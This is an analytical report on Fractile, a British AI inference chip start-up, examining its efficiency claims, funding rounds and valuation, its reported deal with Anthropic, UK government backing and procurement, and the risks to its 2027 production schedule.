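The 2024 press release also promised 20 times the TOPS/W (trillions of operations per second per watt) "of any other system visible to the company today". TOPS/W measures how efficiently a chip does arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to decode, in which the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Kahn reported the goal more broadly, as 20 times the performance per watt of any existing AI hardware. By February 2026 the company was claiming "significantly less energy", without a number, according to City AM's *Fractile pledges £100m UK expansion amid AI chip push*.

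Joules per token are a better measure, and CoreWeave's results allow a rough estimate. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so Rubin used about 10.4 joules per output token at 300 tokens per second per user. At 350 tokens per second, it used 14.1 joules, which is 36% more energy per token for 17% more speed. The GB300 used about 56 joules per token at 300 tokens per second. These figures include cooling and the GPUs that handle prefill.

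A twentyfold improvement on Rubin's energy use would bring the total down to 0.5 joules per token. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, which is 18.5 GB at four bits each. Reading that much from HBM, at the 3.5 picojoules per bit that AMD's Wittig gives, takes about as much as that whole total. Stacked DRAM, at 0.66 picojoules per bit, would cut the energy for these reads to 0.1 joules, but this would reduce Rubin's total by only about 4%.

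Most of the other 10 joules go to prefill, arithmetic, communication, cooling and circuits that draw power while idle. To save much of that, Fractile would have to get more tokens per second out of each watt the whole system draws. The energy claim, like the cost claim, therefore depends mainly on total output. Long contexts would help Fractile somewhat, because the system then reads much more data per token and memory uses a larger share of the energy.

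Nvidia's hardware has also become more efficient since 2024. Converge Digest reports InferenceX results in which the GB300 produced up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A chip 20 times as efficient as an H100 would no longer be unusually efficient at the operating point where the GB300 achieved that gain.

### A test that would settle the claim

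A fair test would run the same model on Fractile's system and on the best GPU system on sale when Fractile's chip ships. In 2027 that will probably be Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA says is in full production, and possibly Rubin with Groq chips. Both systems should run current software, with speculative decoding allowed, since customers will do the same.

For a fair comparison, both machines should use the same number format, or at least produce equally good answers. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers raised the GB300's advantage over the H100 from 65 times to 100 times. Rubin can also store weights in about 3 bits, using a small lookup table. If Fractile's chip works best with its own format, the testers should run the model on the same hard problems on both machines and check that it scores equally well.

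The context lengths tested should match the workloads Fractile is targeting. SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions would be suitable for testing agents, and a further test should use a context of a million tokens. The testers would gradually increase the number of simultaneous users, recording at each step the speed per user, the total output and the electricity used by the whole system, including any separate machines for prefill. Combined with the purchase price, these measurements would give a full curve of cost against speed for each machine.

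To meet the strongest form of the May 2026 claim, Fractile's system would have to deliver 1,000 tokens per second per user at a tenth of the GPU system's cost per token at 40 tokens per second per user. A system that ran at 1,000 for the same cost per token as Rubin at 100 would fall far short of that, but it would still be a major improvement on anything measured so far.

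## What customers, investors and the UK government have committed

Investors have put almost $1 billion into Fractile, Anthropic has reportedly agreed to buy chips, and the UK government has become a shareholder and a customer. They may have seen private test data, but they also have other reasons to back the company. A venture fund can profit from long shots, an AI company wants more than one supplier, and ministers want jobs in Britain.

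### The funding rounds

| Date | Amount raised | Reported valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $15 million | – | Kindred Capital, NATO Innovation Fund, Oxford Science Enterprises |
| Reported in February 2026 | $22.5 million | – | – |
| May 2026 | $220 million | About $1 billion | Accel, Founders Fund, Factorial Funds |
| November 2026 | $720 million | $7 billion | Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed, Redpoint |

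The first row comes from The Next Web (2026) and the second from Sifted. The four rounds total about $978 million, almost three-quarters of which came in November.

EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) attributes the $720 million figure to Goodwin and the $7 billion valuation to Reuters. The valuation is "post-money", meaning that it includes the new cash, according to *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026). The investors therefore valued the company at about $6.3 billion before the round and received roughly a tenth of it. The Cabinet Office described a round "worth over £500 million" and a valuation of over £5 billion. These figures are consistent with the dollar amounts, which were about £530 million and £5.2 billion at November's exchange rate.

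The valuation rose sevenfold in six months, partly because the new figure includes the money raised. If the May figure was also post-money, the shares that existed in May became about 6.3 times as valuable. That is still an unusually large rise for a company that still has no product.

Fractile's valuation probably rose partly because of the market for inference chips as a whole. In August 2026 the American start-up Etched raised $700 million at a valuation of $21 billion, according to The Next Web's *A British AI-chip startup is raising at $6.5bn after an Anthropic deal*. OLIX, another British chip company, reached a valuation of $3.3 billion the same month. The Next Web attributes most of Fractile's rise to Anthropic's reported order. If that is right, the valuation and the order are not independent evidence, because the investors were partly relying on Anthropic's judgement.

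The price also doesn't show that investors expect the chip to work. Suppose success would make Fractile worth $70 billion and failure would make it worthless. An investor who buys at $7 billion would break even on average with a 10% chance of success and triple its money with a 30% chance. If success would make Fractile worth only $21 billion, the same as Etched, the break-even chance would rise to a third. Later share issues and the years before any return would raise these required odds further.

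Venture investors also usually buy preference shares, which entitle them to recover their money before founders and staff get anything if the company sells for a low price. An investor with that protection could accept a $7 billion valuation without believing the whole company was worth that much. Nobody has published the terms of Fractile's shares.

Fractile has a long and varied list of backers, including Alphabet's investment arm CapitalG, as well as BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, which mostly manage money in public markets. Accel and Felicis, which were already investors, invested again. Their return is mildly encouraging because existing investors know a company better than newcomers do, although they also gain when a new round raises the value of their existing stakes.

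### What Anthropic has agreed to

Backing from Anthropic would be better evidence of the chip's value than backing from any fund, because Anthropic knows what its models need from hardware and would have to run the chips as well as pay for them. The public evidence of its interest is three press reports based on unnamed sources.

The Information reported in May 2026 that Fractile and Anthropic were in early talks. In August, Bloomberg reported an initial agreement for Fractile to sell Anthropic about $250 million of chips, which would not be ready for use until 2027. Fractile intended to expand the contract later, but the companies had not agreed on how large it could become. Both declined to comment, according to The Next Web. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had "expressed interest" in becoming an early customer, according to Stanciuc.

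The expression of interest reported in November is weaker than the initial agreement reported in August. The initial agreement may have been a letter of intent or an order that depended on the chip passing certain tests, and a cautious source could describe either as an expression of interest. Or the Financial Times's sources may have known less. The agreement may also have weakened after August, but a collapse is unlikely because investors then paid about what Bloomberg had predicted.

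Bloomberg's sources seem to have been well informed. They described a round of about $600 million at a "pre-money" valuation (the value before the new cash) of $6.5 billion, which adds up to $7.1 billion, close to the final $7 billion. They also said that some of the money was coming in at a lower valuation, so the average investor may have paid less than the headline price. Their accuracy about the round makes their account of Anthropic more credible, though it doesn't prove it.

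Neither company has confirmed an order, but Anthropic has probably agreed to buy chips on conditions that remain private. A large non-refundable deposit would suggest that Anthropic is confident in the design, while an agreement to pay only when working chips arrive would put very little of its money at risk.

The $250 million is modest for a leading AI company. At the illustrative $90,000 per Rubin GPU used earlier, it would buy about 2,800 GPUs, or 39 racks. That much capacity is enough to serve customers, but Anthropic could do without it if Fractile failed to deliver. Fractile would be one of many hedges for Anthropic, which is also designing its own chips and has computing deals with several suppliers.

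### The two public investors

Sovereign AI is a £500 million government venture fund that invests in British AI start-ups. The government launched it in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly. It also offers start-ups support that private investors can't, such as fast-track visas and up to a million hours of GPU time on public machines. The British Business Bank, the state's economic development bank, helps companies get finance to start up and grow in the UK.

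Neither body has disclosed how much it put into Fractile. Shortly before the announcement, the Telegraph reported that Sovereign AI was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds", according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. That seems doubtful. Even £200 million would be 40% of all the fund's money, and the fund had already invested in at least five other companies. That sum would also be well over a third of Fractile's round, yet the four lead investors were all private firms.

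The Sovereign AI fund's website, *Backing British AI Startups*, gives a cheque size of £1 million to £10 million, though the page's description for search engines goes up to £20 million. These are typical amounts and may not be firm limits. The Telegraph may have confused the fund's share with the whole round, which was hundreds of millions of pounds.

A similar deal suggests what the bank might have invested. In April 2026 the British Business Bank put $20 million into a $1.1 billion round for Ineffable Intelligence, a British AI company that Sovereign AI also backed (Bacudo, 2026, *British Business Bank backs UK AI firm with USD $20m*). If the bank also put $20 million into Fractile, and Sovereign AI put in £20 million, together they supplied about 6.5% of the November round and own about 0.7% of the company. This is a guess, and the true figure could be several times higher, but a stake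 of roughly that size would give the state almost no control.

The terms are also private. Sovereign AI advertises that it matches the terms of venture investors, which suggests it bought ordinary venture shares. The government has not mentioned a board seat, a veto over a sale, or any requirement for Fractile to stay in Britain.

In the announcement, Joséphine Kant of Sovereign AI said the fund believes Fractile's approach "has the potential to compete with the very best globally". Leandros Kalisperas, the bank's chief investment officer, said the chips were designed to work faster and at greater capacity. Neither mentioned test results, though they may have seen some, since investors normally examine a company before they buy. Their statements add nothing to Fractile's earlier claims.

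Sovereign AI made a second investment in the same market in August 2026, when it bought a stake in OLIX, again for an undisclosed amount. This was the fund's fifth equity investment, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. James Dacombe founded OLIX in 2024, and Sovereign AI (2026) describes it as designing nearly every part of an inference system, including the chips, the links between them and the software. Backing both companies is sensible if the aim is for Britain to have at least one successful chip maker, but it means the fund's investment in Fractile doesn't show that it prefers Fractile's design to OLIX's.

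### The government as a customer

The government first offered to buy British AI chips in November 2025. According to a letter from the UK government (2025), it would act as a "first customer" and spend up to £100 million on hardware for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence. According to a ministerial statement a few days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government would buy products only once they reached "a high performance benchmark".

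The offer grew in June 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its AI Hardware Plan. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) brings together over £1.1 billion of support for research, skills, procurement and investment. The largest item is a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing time. The budget divides as follows:

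| Part of the supercomputer budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advance purchase of new inference chips | £150 million |
| Later purchase of other specialised chips | £250 million |
| Established suppliers' hardware, data centre and infrastructure | £350 million |

The first item is an "advance market commitment", a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed specification. Governments use such promises because a committed customer makes it easier for a start-up to raise money and finish the product. Here, the hardware must outperform the current state of the art, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

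Fractile was an obvious candidate for the money. The plan includes a short case study of the company, and the accompanying press release names Fractile and OLIX as British companies already leading in AI hardware. However, Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* notes that the plan doesn't require the chips to come from UK-based companies.

DSIT had planned to award the contracts in the summer, but the government did not announce them until early December. Fractile won one, as did OLIX and Lumai, an Oxford company that computes with light. The three contracts total £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). That is £3.2 million less than the budget, and officials have not explained the difference or said how much each company will get, as EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards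 £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) notes.

This is the firmest public customer commitment to Fractile, because the buyer has announced it and Goodwin has welcomed it. He said the hardware would serve researchers and public bodies such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the government. An equal split would give Fractile about £49 million, or $66 million. Adding Anthropic's reported order would bring future sales to about $316 million. Fractile is valued at $7 billion, so investors must expect far larger orders.

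The government hasn't published the specification, so it is unclear how much the award shows about the chip. The specification could require a certain number of tokens per second on a named model, or something much looser. It would also be easier to meet if the chip had to beat the best GPU of 2026 rather than the best on sale when it arrives. If the contract follows the government's definition of these commitments, the state must buy only if Fractile meets the specification, so officials could sign without being sure that the chip would succeed. They also chose three companies with different technologies, apparently to spread the risk.

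The first phase of the government's supercomputer, which will include these chips, should start in early 2028, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026). In July DSIT was still looking for a site with up to 10 megawatts of power for that phase. Fractile could therefore miss its 2027 date by some months and still supply the machine on time.

The investment and the purchase are also deliberately linked, because DSIT wants Sovereign AI to build a "pipeline" of companies whose technology can go into public machines. The state is then both part-owner and customer of the same company, and ministers would find it awkward if the chip failed. The purchase is therefore weaker evidence than an order of the same size from a buyer with no stake in Fractile.

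Under the same plan, DSIT is adding at least £20 million to the £50 million ARIA had already committed to the Scaling Inference Lab, where ARIA and its partner CommonAI test new AI hardware on realistic work. The lab exists partly to reassure customers and investors. A published result from the lab for Fractile's system would be better evidence than any of the commitments so far, even though ARIA has also funded Fractile's research.

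The British Business Bank has another indirect link to Fractile through Pat Gelsinger, who is a personal investor in Fractile and advises the company. Gelsinger is a partner at the American firm Playground Global, and the bank plans to put up to £150 million, its largest fund investment ever, into Playground's new hardware fund. That fund is not among Fractile's reported investors.

### Does Fractile reduce dependence on overseas supply?

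The Cabinet Office cites jobs and growth as reasons for the investment. It also says backing Fractile will reduce Britain's dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains" and help keep the profits from British inventions in the country.

The worry about dependence has some basis. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in June that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall hails ‘Brit-maxxing’ as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race*. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, written the same month, describes how British firms had started to build on an advanced foreign AI model when a decision in another country cut off their access overnight. The university, which runs one of the national AI supercomputers and so has an interest in more public spending, calls this the entire case for sovereign AI.

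But that case concerns access to a model, which a British chip would not have restored. The chip would help only if Britain also had a good enough model to run on it, either its own or one with downloadable weights. Even then, Britain would need enough working chips already installed, since a cut in supply would affect replacements and expansion first.

Fractile's supply chain is largely overseas. Its engineers design the chip in Britain, but its foundry partners are in Taiwan, so a blockade or earthquake that stopped production there would halt supply of Fractile's chips as well as Nvidia's. Fractile avoids the competition for HBM, but only by relying on custom memory.

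Fractile's ownership is also international. Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint are all American, as is the only reported commercial customer. After the May round, Fractile planned to hire in the US and Taiwan as well as the UK, according to Verdict's *Fractile raises 220m funding*. Sovereign AI complained in *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) that British companies have too often had to raise capital abroad. Fractile has now raised a very large amount abroad, with Sovereign AI also taking part.

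The government argues that Britain can be independent without making everything at home. In the AI Hardware Plan, Kendall wrote that Britain "will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains" and would instead build "strategic leverage" in the parts that matter most. The plan also acknowledges that leading-edge factories are concentrated in a few places abroad and that British companies need reliable access to them. On this view, a country that designs chips others want can bargain for the factories, memory or models it needs.

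This position is reasonable but weaker than the claim in the November announcement. If Fractile succeeds, Britain will have skilled engineers, tax revenue and another supplier, but it will still depend on foreign factories. Fractile's chips would also be a small part of public computing at first. The three December contracts together make up about a fifth of the new supercomputer's budget, and an established supplier will provide its general-purpose core.

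Ministers often say that 5% of a trillion-dollar chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of jobs. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and much of a chip's sale price goes to the companies that manufacture and package it. The December contracts come with a smaller estimate of 450 jobs across the three companies.

Fractile's existing jobs are more certain. It employs most of its engineers in Britain, and in February it promised to spend £100 million on its UK operations over three years, including its expansion in Bristol. It did not answer at the time when Sifted asked where the money would come from, but two funding rounds since then have removed that doubt.

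Whether those jobs stay depends partly on who eventually owns the company. Ministers regularly cite Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, as a model, but the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2016 and still owns most of it. Arm kept its headquarters and much of its engineering in Britain, so foreign ownership need not end British work, but most of the investment gains went abroad. If a foreign company tried to buy Fractile, the public investors' stake of around 1% would give them little say. The government would have to rely on the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which allows ministers to block takeovers that threaten national security or attach conditions to them.

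## What the record shows about the path to production in 2027

Goodwin has given 2027 as the year of Fractile's first product since at least May 2025. In Tech.eu's *We are sprinting towards implementation of our first chip* (2025), he said he planned to send the first product chip to the factory in the second half of 2026, and Fractile hoped to have chips in data centres in 2027. He gave the same dates, "if it all comes together", in a 2025 interview with Network World, which GIXtools reposted. Total Telecom reported in February 2026 that Fractile was still aiming for fabrication in the second half of that year.

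*Walter Goodwin biography*, a short profile by Fractile investor Inovia Capital, gives an earlier date, with the first chips due "to be delivered by 2026". The profile is undated but lists Pat Gelsinger as a backer, so it can't be older than January 2025.

"First chip" can mean a test chip, which checks only part of a design, or a finished product that customers can buy. The product's tape-out comes between the two. Fractile has almost certainly made test chips and has not yet sold a product.

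| When | What Fractile or its backers expected | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | First test chips, no production date (Kahn) | Fractile had results from small test silicon by May 2026 |
| Early 2025 | A test-chip tape-out within a month and several test chips that year (Flaherty) | Fractile had prototypes by November 2026 but has not said when it made them |
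| 2025 or later | First chips delivered by 2026 (Inovia Capital) | No reported deliveries to customers |
| May 2025 | Product chip sent to the factory in the second half of 2026, in data centres in 2027 (Tech.eu) | No announced tape-out of the product |
| 2025 | A chip sent off by the end of 2026, a product shipping in 2027 (GIXtools) | No announced tape-out of the product |
| February 2026 | Fabrication in the second half of 2026 (Total Telecom) | No announced start of fabrication |
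| May 2026 | First commercial chip in 2027 (The Next Web) | Not yet due |
| November 2026 | First chip in 2027 (Stanciuc) | Not yet due |

Inovia's date is the only sign of a delay, and Inovia may have meant test chips. Otherwise, the stated schedule has not changed for 18 months. That is only mildly encouraging, because it is easy to keep repeating a date that is still far away. The first product milestone that could show whether Fractile is on time is the tape-out, due by the end of December 2026.

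Nobody has publicly confirmed that tape-out. In May, The Next Web described it as one of the next visible milestones, so it had probably not happened by then. Fractile's November statement, as Evertiq quotes it, describes the stacked design but does not mention a tape-out, which a company announcing a $720 million round would have had good reason to include. This suggests the design had not gone to the factory by 11 November, but the evidence is weak because Fractile never announced the tape-outs of its test chips either.

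### From tape-out to volume supply

Kahn estimates that going from a new chip design to full production takes at least two years. The first of many steps is to finish the design and check it, mostly in simulation. Modern AI chips have tens of billions of transistors, and Fortune (2026) reports that even small errors can cause expensive delays and rework. The factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned mask, so correcting an error after tape-out means making new masks and waiting for new wafers.

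Fractile's chip also needs DRAM made on separate wafers, and the manufacturer has to bond the two parts and package the result. The first finished chips are called first silicon. Fractile's job advertisement for a *Semiconductor Test Engineering Team Leader* indicates how they are then tested. Engineers run the chips on automatic test machines at many combinations of voltage and clock speed to map where they fail. They also check the memory, the vertical connections through the dies and the links between dies, and run the chips hard to find those that will wear out early.

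Engineers have to plan much of a chip's testing before tape-out, because the chip needs built-in circuits for testing itself. Fractile's advertisement for a test leader mentions the $220 million funding round, so the company was still trying to fill the post in May 2026 or later. That would be late to start planning tests for a chip due at the factory by December, though Fractile may already have had other senior test engineers.

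If testing reveals a fault, engineers may be able to work around it in software or switch to a spare circuit. Some faults need changes only to the wiring layers on top of the transistors, which saves time if the factory has kept partly finished wafers. A serious fault can require a second version of the whole chip.

Fractile wants a packaging engineer in Taiwan to oversee three rounds of trial builds. The first round generally tests whether the product works at all, the second whether the final design meets its requirements, and the third whether the production line can make it repeatedly. Fractile's *PCBA Product Engineer* would be at Taiwanese factories while they build the circuit boards, and would test the boards by repeatedly heating and cooling them and switching them on and off.

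Customers then run their own checks, known as qualification. Sacra's *d-Matrix Corsair Head Start* describes this as slow, practical work on power, cooling, rack layout, drivers, model-serving software and purchasing approval. Ordering large numbers of chips makes sense only after qualification, and the factories still have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. If the yield is too low, even a design that performs perfectly in the laboratory can be too expensive to sell.

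Fractile has not published a schedule for these steps, so the durations in the table below are illustrative. The table assumes a tape-out at the end of December 2026, followed by five months to manufacture, bond and package the chips, four months to test them, and three months to get a first system running at a customer's site. The right-hand column adds a serious fault, with one month to correct the design, another five months of manufacturing and two more months of testing.

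| Step | No serious fault | A second version of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | End of December 2026 | End of December 2026 |
| First silicon | End of May 2027 | End of May 2027 |
| First round of testing complete | End of September 2027 | End of September 2027 |
| Corrected design sent to the factory | – | End of October 2027 |
| Corrected chips arrive | – | End of March 2028 |
| Second round of testing complete | – | End of May 2028 |
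| First system running at a customer's site | End of December 2027 | End of August 2028 |

On these assumptions, Fractile can only just meet its date if nothing goes seriously wrong. A second version of the chip would add eight months, which would miss both that date and the start of the government's supercomputer in early 2028. If Fractile taped out in September without announcing it, it would have noticeably more slack.

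Fractile can shorten the schedule by doing some of the work in parallel. Its software engineers already test their programs on a simulator, and they can have much of the compiler and driver ready when the first chips arrive. Depending on what was in them, its test chips may also have exposed some of the faults that would otherwise turn up in 2027. Engineers would have learned little about bonding DRAM to logic from a 2025 test chip that computed in SRAM.

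The 2027 target is also loose, because a single rack at one customer would meet Goodwin's 2025 aim of getting chips into data centres while providing very little inference capacity. According to The Next Web, the $220 million that Fractile raised in May was meant to cover tape-out, software and early customer integration, not a full production ramp. The much larger November round can presumably pay for some of that ramp. Even so, if the first delivery comes in late 2027, volume supply would probably follow in 2028.

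### How d-Matrix's schedule compares

d-Matrix is a useful comparison because it is also bringing stacked DRAM to data centres. Its test chip for the technology, Pavehawk, reached the laboratory in August 2025, and it expects to release the product, Raptor, in 2027. That leaves 16 to 28 months between a test chip in the laboratory and a product, depending on when in 2027 Raptor appears.

If Fractile takes as long, it would have needed a comparable test chip in its laboratory by August 2026 to release a product by the end of 2027. It had prototypes of some kind by November, but it has not said when they arrived or whether they contain stacked DRAM.

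The comparison could be too favorable to Fractile in one respect, since d-Matrix already has a product on the market. Sacra reports that d-Matrix's current platform, Corsair, entered full production in June 2026, with volume shipments to large cloud companies and specialist AI clouds. Corsair customers have already installed d-Matrix's drivers and software and gone through its purchasing process, and some of that work should carry over to Raptor. Fractile has to do everything for the first time, with a new kind of memory.

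The comparison might be too harsh in other respects. Fractile has had more time to see how others handle stacked memory, and it may be using a simpler stack. d-Matrix could also miss its forecast date for Raptor.

Intel and SAIMEMORY have allowed about two years between a prototype of their stacked memory and mass production. Fractile probably needs less time for its own chip, because Intel and SAIMEMORY are developing a new memory product that has to suit many customers. But if Fractile's DRAM supplier is developing a new process, the supplier's schedule may matter more than Fractile's.

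### People and sites

Goodwin said in the Network World interview that building a full hardware and software stack would take more than 100 people and more than $25 million. At the time, Fractile had 32 employees and had designed the hardware and modelled its behaviour. By July 2026 it had more than 100 employees, and it has raised almost 40 times the $25 million.

At least two-thirds of Fractile's staff in July 2026 had therefore joined since that interview, and they have had little time to work together on a chip this difficult. Many have relevant experience, however. The Next Web reports that Fractile has recruited engineers from Nvidia, the British chip designer Imagination Technologies and Graphcore, a Bristol AI chip company that SoftBank bought.

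Besides its London headquarters and Bristol site, Fractile has bases in San Francisco and Taiwan, according to BusinessCloud. BeBeez places the Taiwanese jobs in Taipei. They cover the foundry, packaging and circuit boards, where a production problem can delay everything else. The foundry manager would help set the criteria for tape-out in "future programs", which suggests Fractile had already set the criteria for its first chip when it wrote the job advertisement.

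Reuters' *UK chipmaker Fractile plans $136 million boost for AI chip production* (2026) reports that the three-year, £100 million UK expansion will pay for a larger British engineering team and the new Bristol site. Staff there will assemble and test complete systems rather than manufacture chips, so Fractile will still depend on foreign factories. The site could shorten the last steps, though, because the people who find a fault in a rack will work for the same company as those who designed the chip and software.

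The pledge amounts to about 14% of the money Fractile has raised. Much of the rest will probably go on manufacturing. Well before a chip earns anything, Fractile has to pay for masks, early wafers, packaging and test equipment, and perhaps deposits to reserve factory capacity.

### The departure of Yuhang Song

Yuhang Song, who founded Fractile with Goodwin and was its chief technology officer, left in May 2024, two months before the company announced itself publicly. His departure became news in February 2026, when Sifted reported that it followed internal concerns about his links to China.

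Pratty (2026), in *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations*, attributes this account to three people familiar with the situation. Two of them mentioned that Song had attended a Chinese university with military ties. The university was Beihang in Beijing, where he took his first degree, according to The Star's *Oxford AI star Song Yuhang returns to China* (2026). The United States restricts exports to Beihang, but Britain has not sanctioned it.

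A Fractile spokesperson gave Sifted a different reason, saying that Song "left to pursue other technical and business interests" and that people involved in a technology company's early research often move on. Song did not respond to Sifted, but his web page says he left to pursue his next venture. The Star reports that nobody has suggested misconduct or accused him of transferring intellectual property. Total Telecom called the departure an "expulsion", which goes further than the evidence. Song now leads a laboratory at Nanjing University.

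The technology chief's departure probably has little effect on the 2027 date, although such a loss can set a chip company back badly. Fractile had only 14 employees two months after he left and had not made a test chip, so his successors did most of the detailed engineering. They may also have changed the design, and the public record doesn't show how much of his work survives in it.

### Whether avoiding HBM eases the supply problem

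Many AI chip companies compete for HBM, and Stanciuc reports that Fractile is trying to avoid this constraint. In early 2025, Goodwin told Flaherty that companies copying Nvidia's approach, with GPUs and HBM, would be six to 12 months behind in the queue for manufacturing processes. Fractile planned to use a relatively advanced process, but not the newest.

The argument was strong for the SRAM-based design Flaherty described, because a chip that keeps its whole model in SRAM doesn't need a memory supplier. The 2026 design needs DRAM, so much of the advantage depends on where Fractile gets it.

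The leading HBM makers also make other kinds of DRAM and can shift factory capacity between products. When HBM prices are high, they have less reason to commit wafers and engineers to a custom part for a start-up. If Fractile buys from one of them, its orders will compete with HBM for factory capacity even though its chip doesn't use HBM. A smaller memory maker that doesn't produce HBM would avoid most of that competition, but it would probably offer an older process that stores fewer bits per square millimetre, and memory capacity is already a weakness of stacked chips.

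Fractile needs far less memory than Nvidia, so a small supplier could meet its first orders. But as a small customer, it would have little influence if its only source of custom DRAM fell behind.

Fractile may need ordinary memory too. The advertisement for a test leader describes a chip that connects to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones and some servers. Fractile hasn't explained what the LPDDR is for, but it could ease the capacity problem by holding data that the chip uses less often, such as the KV caches of agents waiting for a tool to finish. LPDDR is a standard product with several suppliers, but a general DRAM shortage would still raise its price or delay it.

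Packaging is another possible bottleneck. Chips that use HBM usually connect to it through an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, or through small silicon bridges. Fractile says its test leader might have to check both interposer and bridge connections. If the final chip uses either, Fractile will compete with HBM-based chips for some of the same packaging capacity. It would also need a factory that can bond DRAM to logic in volume. Fractile also expects its packaging engineer to manage risks with the substrate, the small circuit board under the chip.

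The logic die still needs foundry capacity. An older process would make that easier to get, because the newest AI processors use the most advanced lines, but Fractile has not said which process it will use.

Avoiding HBM therefore spares Fractile one shortage but makes it dependent on a particular DRAM maker and bonding process. That could be a good trade if Fractile has reserved capacity under a binding contract, but it has not announced one. Until it does, avoiding HBM is a weak reason to expect chips on time, because a late DRAM wafer would delay the product just as a late shipment of HBM would.
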